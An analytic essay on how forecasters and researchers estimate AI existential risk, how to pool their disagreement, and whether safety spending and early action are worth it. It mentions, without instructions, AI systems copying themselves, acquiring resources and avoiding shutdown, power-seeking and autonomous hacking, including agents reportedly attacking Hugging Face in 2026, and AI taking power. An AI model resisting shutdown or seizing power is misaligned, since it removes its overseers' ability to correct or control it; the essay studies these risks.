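The median member of each group would not change their estimate if American economic growth averaged 4% a year to 2030, if the government required companies to test AI before release, or if AI became a partisan issue, although these are popular topics. Participants disagreed about what much faster growth, above 15% worldwide in a single year, would mean. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no connection. Some would take it as evidence that AI had become dangerously powerful, and others as evidence that people had managed to control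 it.

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the wild. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, was at 0.2% and would hardly move either way. Yael was at 22.9%, and would go up to 30.5% if METR found these abilities and down to 19.4% if it did not. The gap between them would therefore grow to about 30 points or shrink to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's forecasts of the event itself into a probability of 22%, which gives an expected gap of

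0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

compared with 22.7 at the start. On their own measure, which works with logarithms, the question closes 5.35% of the gap.

So the best question anyone found would leave about 95% of the disagreement in place. It would reduce the disagreement mainly by reassuring the concerned if METR did not find these abilities. If METR did find them, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought there was only a 1% chance that METR would.

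However, people are poor judges of what would change their minds. The concerned participants did not expect new policies to affect their estimates much, but three of them later lowered their estimates because of policy. They also considered how the risk of existential catastrophe would change if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. Their median answer was 37% after ten minutes' thought, which was higher than their starting estimate, and 17% after an hour's thought, which was lower.

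Events in 2026 may test some of these answers early. One question was whether, by 2030, developers would disable an expensive AI system after it sought power, a term that included autonomous hacking. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance, and said it would only double their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, to 0.2%. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face could qualify if the developer destroyed or disabled the system in response.

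### The same people, asked about different disasters

In this study, an existential catastrophe meant human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the population stayed below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition excludes a world where AI has permanently taken power and eight billion people live comfortably but have no say in how it is run, which Carlsmith would count as an existential catastrophe. One concerned participant lowered their estimate during the project because they had come to think AI was more likely to take over without causing extinction or collapse.

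When the organisers changed the event, the gap changed with it.

| What AI causes | Sceptics' median | Concerned median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| Death of over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Any of several severe harms by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |
| Any of the same harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

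The severe harms in the last two rows include extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The sceptics spread this risk over ten centuries, and the concerned group put nearly all of it before 2100.

The near agreement in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody has a record of forecasting over 1,000 years and people tend to give moderate answers to vague questions about very long periods. The sceptics' medians for the separate periods also add up to about 40%, which doesn't fit well with their 30% for the whole. Their figure of 7.6% by 2100 deserves more attention. It means that even the group labelled sceptics thinks AI has about a one in thirteen chance of doing terrible harm this century. Several of them disliked the label, and one considered even a 1% chance of mass death "too damn high".

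A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study shares most of the concerned group's estimates, but thinks extinction is perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome of some kind. Someone with that view could honestly report a P(doom) of 5% if "doom" means extinction, or 25% if it means any extremely bad outcome.

### Two pictures of the world

Both groups thought powerful AI was likely this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would beat humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies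 might decide against using the most powerful systems.

They also disagreed about what goals AI would have. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.02%. The sceptics argued that AI could have a huge range of goals, few of which require killing everyone. The concerned replied with Bostrom's argument about instrumental convergence, which both sides knew well. The sceptics thought it showed that an AI might come to threaten people, but not that this was likely.

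This reflected a difference about evidence. Many sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. One of its members explained that sceptics list what must go wrong for humanity to die out, whereas the concerned list what must go right for it to survive. Those two lists led to the very different answers in Carlsmith's kind of calculation. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that sceptics generally see the world as more resilient, and that people differ about how well humanity can coordinate.

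Neither starting point is foolish. But people can't use a forecast about METR's findings to decide which one suits a technology with no close precedent, so the cruxes unsurprisingly did little to narrow the disagreement.

### Whether sceptics just don't know the arguments

Field explains the disagreement more simply, as a split between two clusters of beliefs. He emailed 1,090 people who work in AI, most of them authors at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 answered. Respondents in one cluster regard AI as a controllable tool, think its risks are overstated and believe that someone can always turn it off. Those in the other expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and want researchers to worry about catastrophe.

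These clusters are tendencies, and many people fit neither. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures total 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They might well think that the danger is real and that Yudkowsky exaggerates it.

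Field also found that 63% of respondents had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it, and that those who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated. He suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

Even a stronger correlation would not show that learning the concepts makes people worry. People who are already worried have more reason to read about the concepts, and people who spend time with others who discuss AI risk are likely to pick up both the vocabulary and the concern. The sample makes this problem worse because it included about eight safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. They know the terms because of their job, and they probably chose the job because they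 were worried.

In the one part of his survey that could show cause and effect, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the test could have missed a modest effect. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent 80 hours with the same ideas and hardly changed their minds either. Ignorance doesn't explain why people who have thought about the risk for weeks still disagree, though it may explain why some AI researchers have never thought about it.

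### What an onlooker should believe

Suppose someone has no strong view and wants to take both groups seriously. The obvious method is to average their final medians, 20% and 0.12%, which gives about 10%. Another method, the one Rosenberg and colleagues used to combine Blake's and Yael's forecasts, is to take the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the concerned group's are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 and the sceptics' are about 0.0012. Then

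√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173,

which corresponds to a probability of about 1.7%. Both methods weigh the groups equally, but one answer is six times the other.

The ordinary average suits an onlooker who thinks one group is right about the world and the other is wrong, but can't tell which. If each group is equally likely to be right, the probability of catastrophe is about 10%. The sceptics' exact figure hardly matters, since replacing 0.12% with zero lowers the average by only 0.06 percentage points.

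The geometric mean is more natural if both groups are making noisy estimates of the same quantity and are equally likely to overestimate or underestimate it by a given factor. If everyone then learns something that doubles the odds of catastrophe, the geometric mean also gives the same result whether the onlooker updates the estimates before or after pooling them. The ordinary average gives 16.8% if the onlooker updates first and 18.3% if they pool first.

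A single overconfident person can badly distort the geometric mean of odds. One sceptic began the study at 0.0000001%, or one in a billion, although nobody could have evidence good enough to justify that estimate. The geometric mean of that person's odds and the concerned group's gives a probability of about 0.002%, while the ordinary average is 10%.

No method of combining forecasts can correct for an unrepresentative sample. The institute chose equal numbers of sceptics and concerned people because it wanted them to debate, so neither 10% nor 1.7% describes what informed people as a group believe. For the XPT's extinction estimates of 3% and 0.38%, the two methods give 1.7% and 1.1%, so the choice of method matters much less when the groups are closer. We can't use track records to decide how much weight to give each group either, because forecasters' accuracy in the XPT had no clear link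 with their beliefs about long-term risks.

Unlike the onlooker, the participants already had views. Philosophers have asked what someone in that position should do on meeting an epistemic peer who disagrees, meaning a person who is equally well informed and equally likely to be right. David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. On the conciliatory view, if they are equally good at arithmetic, both should become much less confident, and neither should insist that the other made the mistake. If both groups had applied this view strictly, they would have moved most of the way towards each other.

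*The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (Kelly 2005) defends the steadfast view, which holds that what matters is what the evidence supports. Someone who has assessed the evidence correctly has no reason to abandon the right answer because someone else has made a mistake. But the person who made the mistake feels just as sure. Steadfastness can be right for whichever group has read the evidence well, but it doesn't help either group find out whether it has done so.

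The participants behaved as if they held the steadfast view, though many of them may simply have doubted that the others were peers. Adam Elga favours conciliation but allows for this in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), because two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, which gives each grounds for thinking the other's judgement poor on the whole subject. The study suggests something similar, since the most informative question to be settled by 2030 was, for each group, whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned would lower their estimate from 25% to 6% if leading alignment researchers halved theirs, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people expect those they trust to change their minds for good reasons.

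That may excuse the participants, but an onlooker who hasn't taken a side can't dismiss either group so easily. If the onlooker takes an ordinary average of the two groups' estimates, weighted by how likely each group is to be right, then giving the concerned group even one chance in twenty keeps the probability of extinction or collapse by 2100 above 1%. The onlooker would need an argument that the concerned group is almost certainly wrong to justify a much lower figure, and an equally good argument against the sceptics to justify one as high as 20%.

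## Whether an uncertain risk is reason enough to work on it now

Uncertainty about whether the risk is closer to the sceptics' 0.12% or the concerned group's 20% doesn't settle whether anyone should be working on the problem. People insure houses that will almost certainly never burn down, because an affordable premium protects them from a ruinous loss. The argument for working on AI risk has the same form, and its simplest version counts only people who are alive today.

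There are about 8 billion of them. If a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone, the sceptics' estimate comes to

0.0012 × 8 billion = 9.6 million

expected deaths, and the concerned group's to 1.6 billion. These are averages: on the sceptics' view, AI will most likely kill nobody in this way, but there is a small chance that it will kill billions. The figures are rough, since both estimates run to 2100 and many people now alive will have died of something else by then.

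A large number of expected deaths is a reason to work on a risk only if someone can lower that risk. If nobody can, a funder would do better to buy malaria nets. Work that lowers the probability of catastrophe by *d* prevents *d* × 8 billion expected deaths, so removing a hundredth of the risk prevents 96,000 expected deaths on the sceptics' estimate and 16 million on the concerned group's. But removing a tenth of the risk on the sceptics' low estimate prevents six times as many expected deaths as removing a ten-thousandth of it on the concerned group's high one.

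### What a reduction is worth

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply to catastrophes the method that American agencies use for road safety. They propose measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They expect the measures together to lower by at least 0.1 percentage points the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people.

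Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the benefit comes only after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion, still more than the measures cost.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds consistent with what we know about ours, and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This is a modest claim, but they illustrate it without proving it. The measures would break even at about 0.06 percentage points.

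The same prices show what $10 billion of AI safety work would have to achieve on its own. It would pay for itself if it lowered the risk over the decade by about 0.0015 percentage points. Spread evenly to 2100, the sceptics' 0.12% is about 0.016% per decade, so the work would have to remove a tenth of the risk. The concerned group's 20% is about 3% per decade, and the work would only have to remove one part in two thousand. A sceptic can reasonably doubt that the money would achieve this much. Someone in the concerned group could hardly doubt it without thinking that safety research is useless or harmful. (Both thresholds would be much lower if the calculation counted lives outside the United States.)

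Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's economic output to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person.

How much to spend on safety depends on how much risk the spending would remove. In Jones's main example, AI brings a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, and safety spending could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, even if we give no weight to future generations.

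Jones also works out when the best policy is to spend nothing. This is roughly when

*e* × *T* × *W* < 1,

where *e* is the share of the removable risk that a year's output would eliminate, *T* is the number of years available, and *W* is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of output. In the main example this product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. But if the risk is the sceptics' 0.12% instead of 1%, the product is only 0.36, and a selfish society should spend nothing on AI safety. Jones tried 10 million random combinations of assumptions, with the risk anywhere from zero to 2%. In about a third of them the right amount was nothing, and in 65% it was at least 1% of output a year.

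So people who accept the sceptics' number can't assume that the work is worth funding. But Jones's main example uses a rather pessimistic estimate of what the first money spent would achieve, which implies that $400 billion would remove about half a percent of the total risk. Shulman and Thornley expect their measures to remove at least 5% of the risk they consider, and think a better estimate is about 27%, though most of their money would go on pandemics rather than AI. If the risk is 0.12%, safety spending would only have to be about three times as effective as Jones assumes to be worth starting. That is plausible in a small field where researchers haven't yet tried many of the cheap ideas, but nobody has measured how effective the spending would be.

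### Waiting for better evidence

Toby Ord argues in Forethought's essay that governments should not wait until they know more about when AI will transform the world. He thinks this uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until the change is already happening, when there will be time only for "knee-jerk" responses. A government that waits is therefore choosing the bluntest and least effective measures, even if it thinks it has not chosen anything yet. Ord compares ministers who pick whichever date suits them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before because experts also think it may not.

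The case for waiting is that information has value, which economists call option value when waiting keeps a choice open. Suppose a safety programme costs 10 units. There is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous, and in that case the programme does 200 units of good. Otherwise the money is wasted. Starting now is worth

0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10.

If the government waits, learns the truth and pays only if AI is dangerous, the value is

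0.1 × (200 − 10) = 19.

Waiting is almost twice as good. But its value falls to 9.5 if the truth comes out in time in only half of the cases, and to 9 if the truth always comes out in time but the late programme does half as much good. The government should wait only if it will probably get an answer early enough and will lose little by starting late. Ord denies the first condition, and the second is doubtful for slow work such as founding a research field.

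Some information does arrive early, though. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 gave researchers something to study that nobody had in 2020, and Amodei's comparison of early models to bacteria implies that some safety research was better left until later. This supports postponing particular experiments, but it supports postponing everything much less, because someone must first train the researchers who will do the experiments.

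Option value can also count against building AI quickly. A society that delays a dangerous system can still launch it later, but can't undo a launch after losing control. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman which found that adopting a transformative technology late can be best if its potential harm is irreversible. In an earlier model, Jones had found that people might accept fairly large risks from AI if it also lowered death rates. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended that model to let society pause deployment and work on safety, and to let the economy grow without advanced AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk, because the alternative to launching now is no longer stagnation.

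The more serious objection to early action is that it could do harm. A device built to push asteroids away from the Earth, for example, could also push one towards it, and Ord is among those who think that developing one would be a bad idea. In AI, people who feared the technology introduced DeepMind's founders to their first major investor. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. A law written for current AI systems may also entrench existing companies.

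High stakes don't make up for uncertainty about whether a project will help or harm. If a project has a 60% chance of removing a hundredth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding a hundredth, it removes only a five-hundredth on average. If the chances are equal, the project does no good on average, whether the risk is 0.12% or 20%, and a higher risk makes a harmful project worse. The harm from a mistake also depends on whether people can undo it. A government can stop funding a research programme that turns out to be useless, but it may struggle to abolish a licensing system that large companies rely on. Uncertainty is therefore a better reason to delay restrictive laws than to delay research or efforts to learn who is building what.

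### Pascal's mugging

Many people distrust arguments that multiply a small probability by a huge loss, and in one well-known case this reasoning goes badly wrong. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. If the victim thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the stranger is telling the truth, and the stranger threatens a quintillion people, the expected loss is a thousand lives, so paying seems worthwhile. If the victim finds the threat less believable, the stranger can make up for it by threatening more people.

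The victim can't escape just by giving bigger threats lower probabilities. Under the usual formal versions of Occam's razor, a hypothesis with a longer description is less probable, but some very short descriptions specify very large numbers. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes in it. Adding an arrow hardly lengthens the description, so the number of threatened victims grows far faster than the probability shrinks.

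*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue between a mugger and Blaise Pascal, the philosopher whose wager was about an infinite reward. Pascal hands over his wallet in return for a promise of magic the next day. The mugger insists that his powers are finite, so the oddities of infinity can't explain the result.

Defenders of work on AI risk reply that a Pascal's mugging requires a tiny probability as well as an enormous stake. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on Pascal's mugging, people misapply the term to anything with high stakes. Even the sceptics' 0.12%, or about 1 in 830, is higher than an American's chance of dying in a car accident over ten years, which is about 1 in 1,000 by Shulman and Thornley's figures, and nobody considers buying a seat belt a case of Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky, who named the problem, thinks paying the mugger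 is a mistake and has argued that people should not defend work on existential risk by appealing to tiny probabilities.

This answers the objection for humanity as a whole, but a single person usually has a far smaller effect. Suppose 10,000 researchers will together lower the risk by one percentage point over their careers. On average, each of them has a one in a million chance of preventing the catastrophe. Multiplying that chance by 8 billion people gives 8,000 lives, far more than a doctor saves. But like the mugger's argument, this calculation multiplies a tiny probability by a huge benefit.

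The topic page compares this with voting. One vote almost never decides an election, but the result affects millions of people, and few would call that an irrational reason to vote. If the 10,000 researchers all ignored any chance below one in 100,000, none of them would work on the problem, although together they would reduce the risk by a full percentage point. Unlike the mugger's victim, they are part of a joint effort, so it makes more sense to ask first whether that effort has a reasonable chance of success, and then whether one more person adds anything to it.

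The problem returns when the joint effect is also tiny, or when nobody has any evidence for it. For example, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley suppose in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (2021) that £1 billion of grants could lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%. A donation of £10,000 would then have a one in 10 billion chance of preventing it. They put the expected number of future people at 100 trillion or more, so the donation would do at least as much expected good as saving 10,000 lives.

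If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the same donation saves 0.8 lives. Greaves and colleagues say the best charities working on present problems save about four lives for the same money, so a donor who doesn't count future people should prefer those. The grants would have to lower the risk by 0.005% to save as many. Nobody knows whether a billion pounds would lower it by 0.001%, 0.005% or nothing, and it's also hard to be sure that such a small effect isn't harmful. A donor who relies on the 100 trillion future people to make up for this ignorance is in much the same position as Pascal.

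### Adding future generations

Many people in the AI-risk community do count future generations, and believe that this makes the case for their work overwhelming. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that a high estimate of the risk undermines that belief. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, begins with a simple model in which humanity has the same probability *r* of going extinct in every century, and each century it survives has the same value *v*. The expected value of the future is

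*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If the risk is 20% per century, humanity probably won't last long, so the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. At a risk of 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. If humanity survives, it gets this century, worth *v*, and then faces the same future as before, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. These add up to *v*/*r*, so the work is worth

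*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

The risk cancels out, so removing 1% of this century's risk is worth 0.01*v* whether the risk is 20% or 0.12%. When the risk is high, the work is more likely to save humanity this century, but humanity is also more likely to die out soon afterwards anyway. If we count only the present generation, the risk doesn't cancel out, which is why the expected deaths at the start of this section differed so much.

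More generous assumptions don't change the result by much. If each century is better than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, removing 1% of a 20% risk this century is worth 0.05*v*. Removing 1% of the risk in every future century, instead of only in this one, is worth about the same.

The result changes completely if the risk is high now and will soon be low, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk falls to *s* after this century. Surviving is then worth *v*/*s* and not *v*/*r*, so the work is worth

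*f* × *r* × *v*/*s*.

With *f* = 1%, *r* = 20% and *s* = 0.1%, this comes to 2*v*, which is 200 times as much as before. A high risk now makes the work more valuable again, because there is a long future to lose. But the fall has to come soon. In Thorstad's model, the value of removing 1% of this century's risk shrinks as the dangerous period gets longer:

| Centuries at 20% risk before it falls to 0.1% | Value of the work |
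|---|---|
| 1 | 2*v* |
| 2 | 1.6*v* |
| 5 | 0.83*v* |
| 10 | 0.28*v* |
| 20 | 0.04*v* |
| 50 | 0.01*v* |

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall like this. Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds that neither gives much detail about how this would happen or why it would make such a difference. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in ten thousand per century. A superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would almost certainly deal with a colony on Mars too.

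Thorstad takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument most seriously. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this can eventually push the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that consumption drives the risk in that model, while the dangers that worry people most come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, and people who worry about existential risk constantly complain that societies don't.

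Thorstad leaves out an argument that matters a great deal here: AI itself could end the dangerous period. He mentions the possibility in a footnote but says that it raises too many questions to settle in one paper. The danger from building the first superintelligence may arise only once. If people get through it with a system that does what they want, that risk will be over, and the system could help them avoid wars and stop engineered diseases.

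This seems the best reason to expect a large fall in risk, but it requires a lot to go right. The formula depends on the total risk, so removing the risk from AI is not enough if other technologies still carry a 10% risk of extinction per century. Better AI might also invent new weapons faster than defences. And if a single system becomes powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe, people may have no say in anything else.

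Someone who finds the fall unlikely should still not ignore it. Give it a 10% chance, and suppose that otherwise the risk stays at 20% for ever. Removing 1% of this century's risk is then worth

0.1 × 2*v* + 0.9 × 0.01*v* ≈ 0.21*v*,

about twenty times as much as if the fall were impossible. Nearly all of this comes from the hopeful case, and a 10% chance is too large to dismiss as a mugging. To keep the value close to 0.01*v*, Thorstad would need to show that the fall is very improbable. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, his working paper of 2022, called the hypothesis "probably false". The later version claims only that it is not well supported, and neither claim is strong enough.

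Even 0.01*v* is equivalent to about 100 million lives if 10 billion people live in each century. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable, but he disputes that it is astronomically more valuable than fighting poverty or disease.

### Precaution and ordinary cost-benefit analysis

The precautionary principle appeals to some people who don't trust the probabilities enough to calculate with them. Its mild form is the rule that scientific uncertainty doesn't excuse a government from taking cost-effective measures against serious harm. Anyone who accepts Ord's argument against waiting already accepts that rule. In the strict form, nobody may do something that might be dangerous until they have shown that it is safe, which is close to MIRI's rule for superintelligence.

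The strict form of the precautionary principle forbids any action that carries a risk, even an unproven one. This is attractive when one mistake could be final, but it would forbid halting AI as well as building it, because a halt is dangerous too. Sick people would die waiting for cures, and governments might go to war to enforce the ban. To decide which one to forbid, somebody still has to compare the probabilities and losses on each side.

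Cost-benefit analysis weighs a risk explicitly against the benefits of taking it, but the result depends heavily on whose lives are counted. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of attempts to stop a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the Earth, values 6 billion lives at $5 million each, for a total loss of $30 quadrillion. If the chance of disaster were one in 50 million, the expected loss would be $600 million, which a court could reasonably weigh against the value of the physics. A second calculation in the study assumes a population of 6 billion lasting another 5 billion years and values each year of life at $129,000. Even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of disaster then gives an expected loss of nearly $4 billion. No physicist could rule out a chance that small, so a court that used the second calculation would have to ban almost any new experiment.

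Shulman and Thornley think governments should keep to the ordinary method for a similar reason. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, a government should demand extreme sacrifices today for minuscule reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never come out, and voters would not accept that. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of their proposal's benefit to Americans, or $517 billion, would go to people who are already alive. That is more than the proposal costs, so even a voter who cares nothing about future generations has a reason to support it.

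The case for governments to fund AI safety research, and to start before the evidence is in, therefore doesn't depend on any claim about future generations, unless the risk is as low as the sceptics think and the research is also ineffective. But the research can be much less cost-effective and still be worth funding for a government that will pay $7 million to save a life than for a donor who can save one for £2,500. It can therefore clearly merit state funding and still not be the best use of a private donation. Showing that it is the best use requires either good evidence that the work is unusually effective or a claim about future generations.

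Someone who rejects claims of that kind may still care about future generations. Greaves and colleagues concede that extinction would not be so bad on the view that only improving people's lives matters, not creating new people. But they point out that AI might also shape the lives of everyone who comes later, and on this view it still matters whether those lives go well.

It is much harder to say how much risk people should accept in order to have superintelligence at all. Bostrom's simplest calculation, which counts only the years of life that people alive today would gain, allows a risk of up to 97%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) instead models a planner who weighs the benefits of AI for society against an immediate, one-off risk of extinction. This planner refuses any risk above 0.28%, a limit that is higher than the sceptics' 0.12% but far below the concerned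 group's 20%. The planner would also give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate a risk of about 1%, but no one is offering a way to eliminate the risk completely.

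## Which arrival dates to plan for

The best project for someone working on AI risk depends on when powerful AI arrives. Nobody knows the date, so people have to judge projects by how they would turn out across a range of dates. A researcher who needs five years to establish a new field will have achieved very little if powerful AI arrives in three. If it takes twenty, someone who spent the whole time fixing faults in each new model may never have got round to the harder problems.

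### Which work is better early

Ord asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) whether an hour of work against a distant threat does more good early or late.

He argues for waiting because people can't see a distant threat in detail, a problem he calls nearsightedness. He imagines a woman who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the biggest risk, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or that working on regulation would have helped more. In any of these cases, her choice wasn't foolish, but she would have achieved more by working later, when she knew what mattered.

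Other considerations favour an early start. A movement heading in the wrong direction should find out soon, because the mistake does more damage every year. Ord calls working out the right direction "course setting". Self-improvement, such as taking a degree or making an organisation run better, also brings benefits for longer if it comes first. Growth can matter even more, because new members can recruit others. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting might well produce a hundred hours of work later, but warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

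Ord's last consideration is serial depth. Some stages of research may have to be done one after another, just as builders can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth. Ord was least sure about this consideration, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

Ord concluded that people should first build up money, influence and supporters, which can be used against any threat, and leave most research on specific dangers until later. He thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growing these resources was worth ten times as much. These are guesses, and he allowed for exceptions, such as early research that shows whether a risk is credible or makes the subject respectable enough to attract other academics.

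This advice assumed that there was plenty of time. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. His median for transformative AI is now 2038. The two forecasts are about different events, but the dates are close, and the expected wait has fallen from 26 years in 2014 to 12 now. A movement that grows by 15% a year becomes 38 times as large in 26 years, but only about five times as large in 12 and 1.3 times in two. Researchers can also see the threat more clearly than they could in 2014. By Ord's reasoning, research on specific dangers deserves a much larger share of the effort today.

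### Planning for a wide range of dates

In a 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord advises planners to consider a broad range of arrival dates rather than adopt a short or long timeline. He argues that anyone with a narrow forecast must think that equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be right. Even forecasters well known for expecting AI soon give wide ranges. A reader of the essay pointed out that, in the AI Futures Project's forecasts, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence runs from 2027 to 2195 and Eli Lifland's from 2028 to 2165.

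Another reader complained that Ord's threshold is too vague, since people could argue for years about whether AI was able to take over. Ord replied that he wants to forecast a deadline, the date by which people must have solved alignment or paused development. A more precise threshold, such as AI being able to replace 99% of remote workers, would still leave planners to work out how the date it is met relates to the deadline. He is right that planners need to know the deadline, although nobody will be able to score his forecast without dispute.

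If AI arrives late, it will arrive in a different world. In 2028 the American president, the leading companies and the main technical methods will probably be the same as today. By 2035, Ord suggests, China may make its own advanced chips or have invaded Taiwan, a crash may have ruined today's leading AI companies, and unemployment may have made the public much more supportive of regulation. People who warned of imminent danger may have lost credibility. He therefore advises against plans that depend on the details of current politics, and against giving up principles to please whoever is in power now.

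Ord's example of slow work is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. He once thought it was too late to write another book, but now considers the argument for that weaker than it looked. He estimates that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI comes first. The best option is often several times better than the next one, so it can lose much of its value and still be the best.

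The 80% depends on Ord's curve. Kokotajlo's median in March was 2030, so on his curve a book begun that month would probably be too late, and would keep less than half of its value. But in an interview by Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord said that a loss of 20% or 50% hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative.

Ord's examples show that slow projects can have enormous effects, but not that a typical one will. He points to Giving What We Can, the charitable pledge he launched with Will MacAskill in 2009, which more than 10,000 people have since joined; AI governance, which was barely a field ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners; and his own book *The Precipice*. All of these succeeded, and most of the books and organisations that came to nothing go unnoticed.

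Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little to prepare for an early arrival. He suspects that people already working on AI risk focus on it too much, and thinks they probably underrate work that takes five years or more.

### Why an early arrival may deserve more attention

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments on the Forethought essay. He accepts that forecasts should cover a wide range of dates, but thinks most people in the field should still concentrate on early arrival. He gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. His argument also relies on leverage, or how much a unit of work reduces the risk if AI arrives at a given date.

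Greenblatt thinks safety work can achieve more if AI comes soon, partly because few people will have worked on the problem by 2028, so each of them makes a larger difference. By 2045, governments may have put thousands of researchers on it. An early arrival is also easier to plan for, because the companies and methods involved will be much like today's. Greenblatt expects it to be more dangerous too, so there is more risk to remove. He adds that people think better about a problem when it is close and concrete.

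He also expects work aimed at an early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, and is less confident of the reverse. Delaney argues similarly in *What timelines to act on* that people who prepare for an early arrival will have time to make a new plan if AI comes late, but people who prepare for a late arrival won't if it comes early. This is a good reason to do urgent work first, but it doesn't apply to everything. Delaney notes that nobody can build a community in a hurry at the end, so putting off that kind of work loses most of its value.

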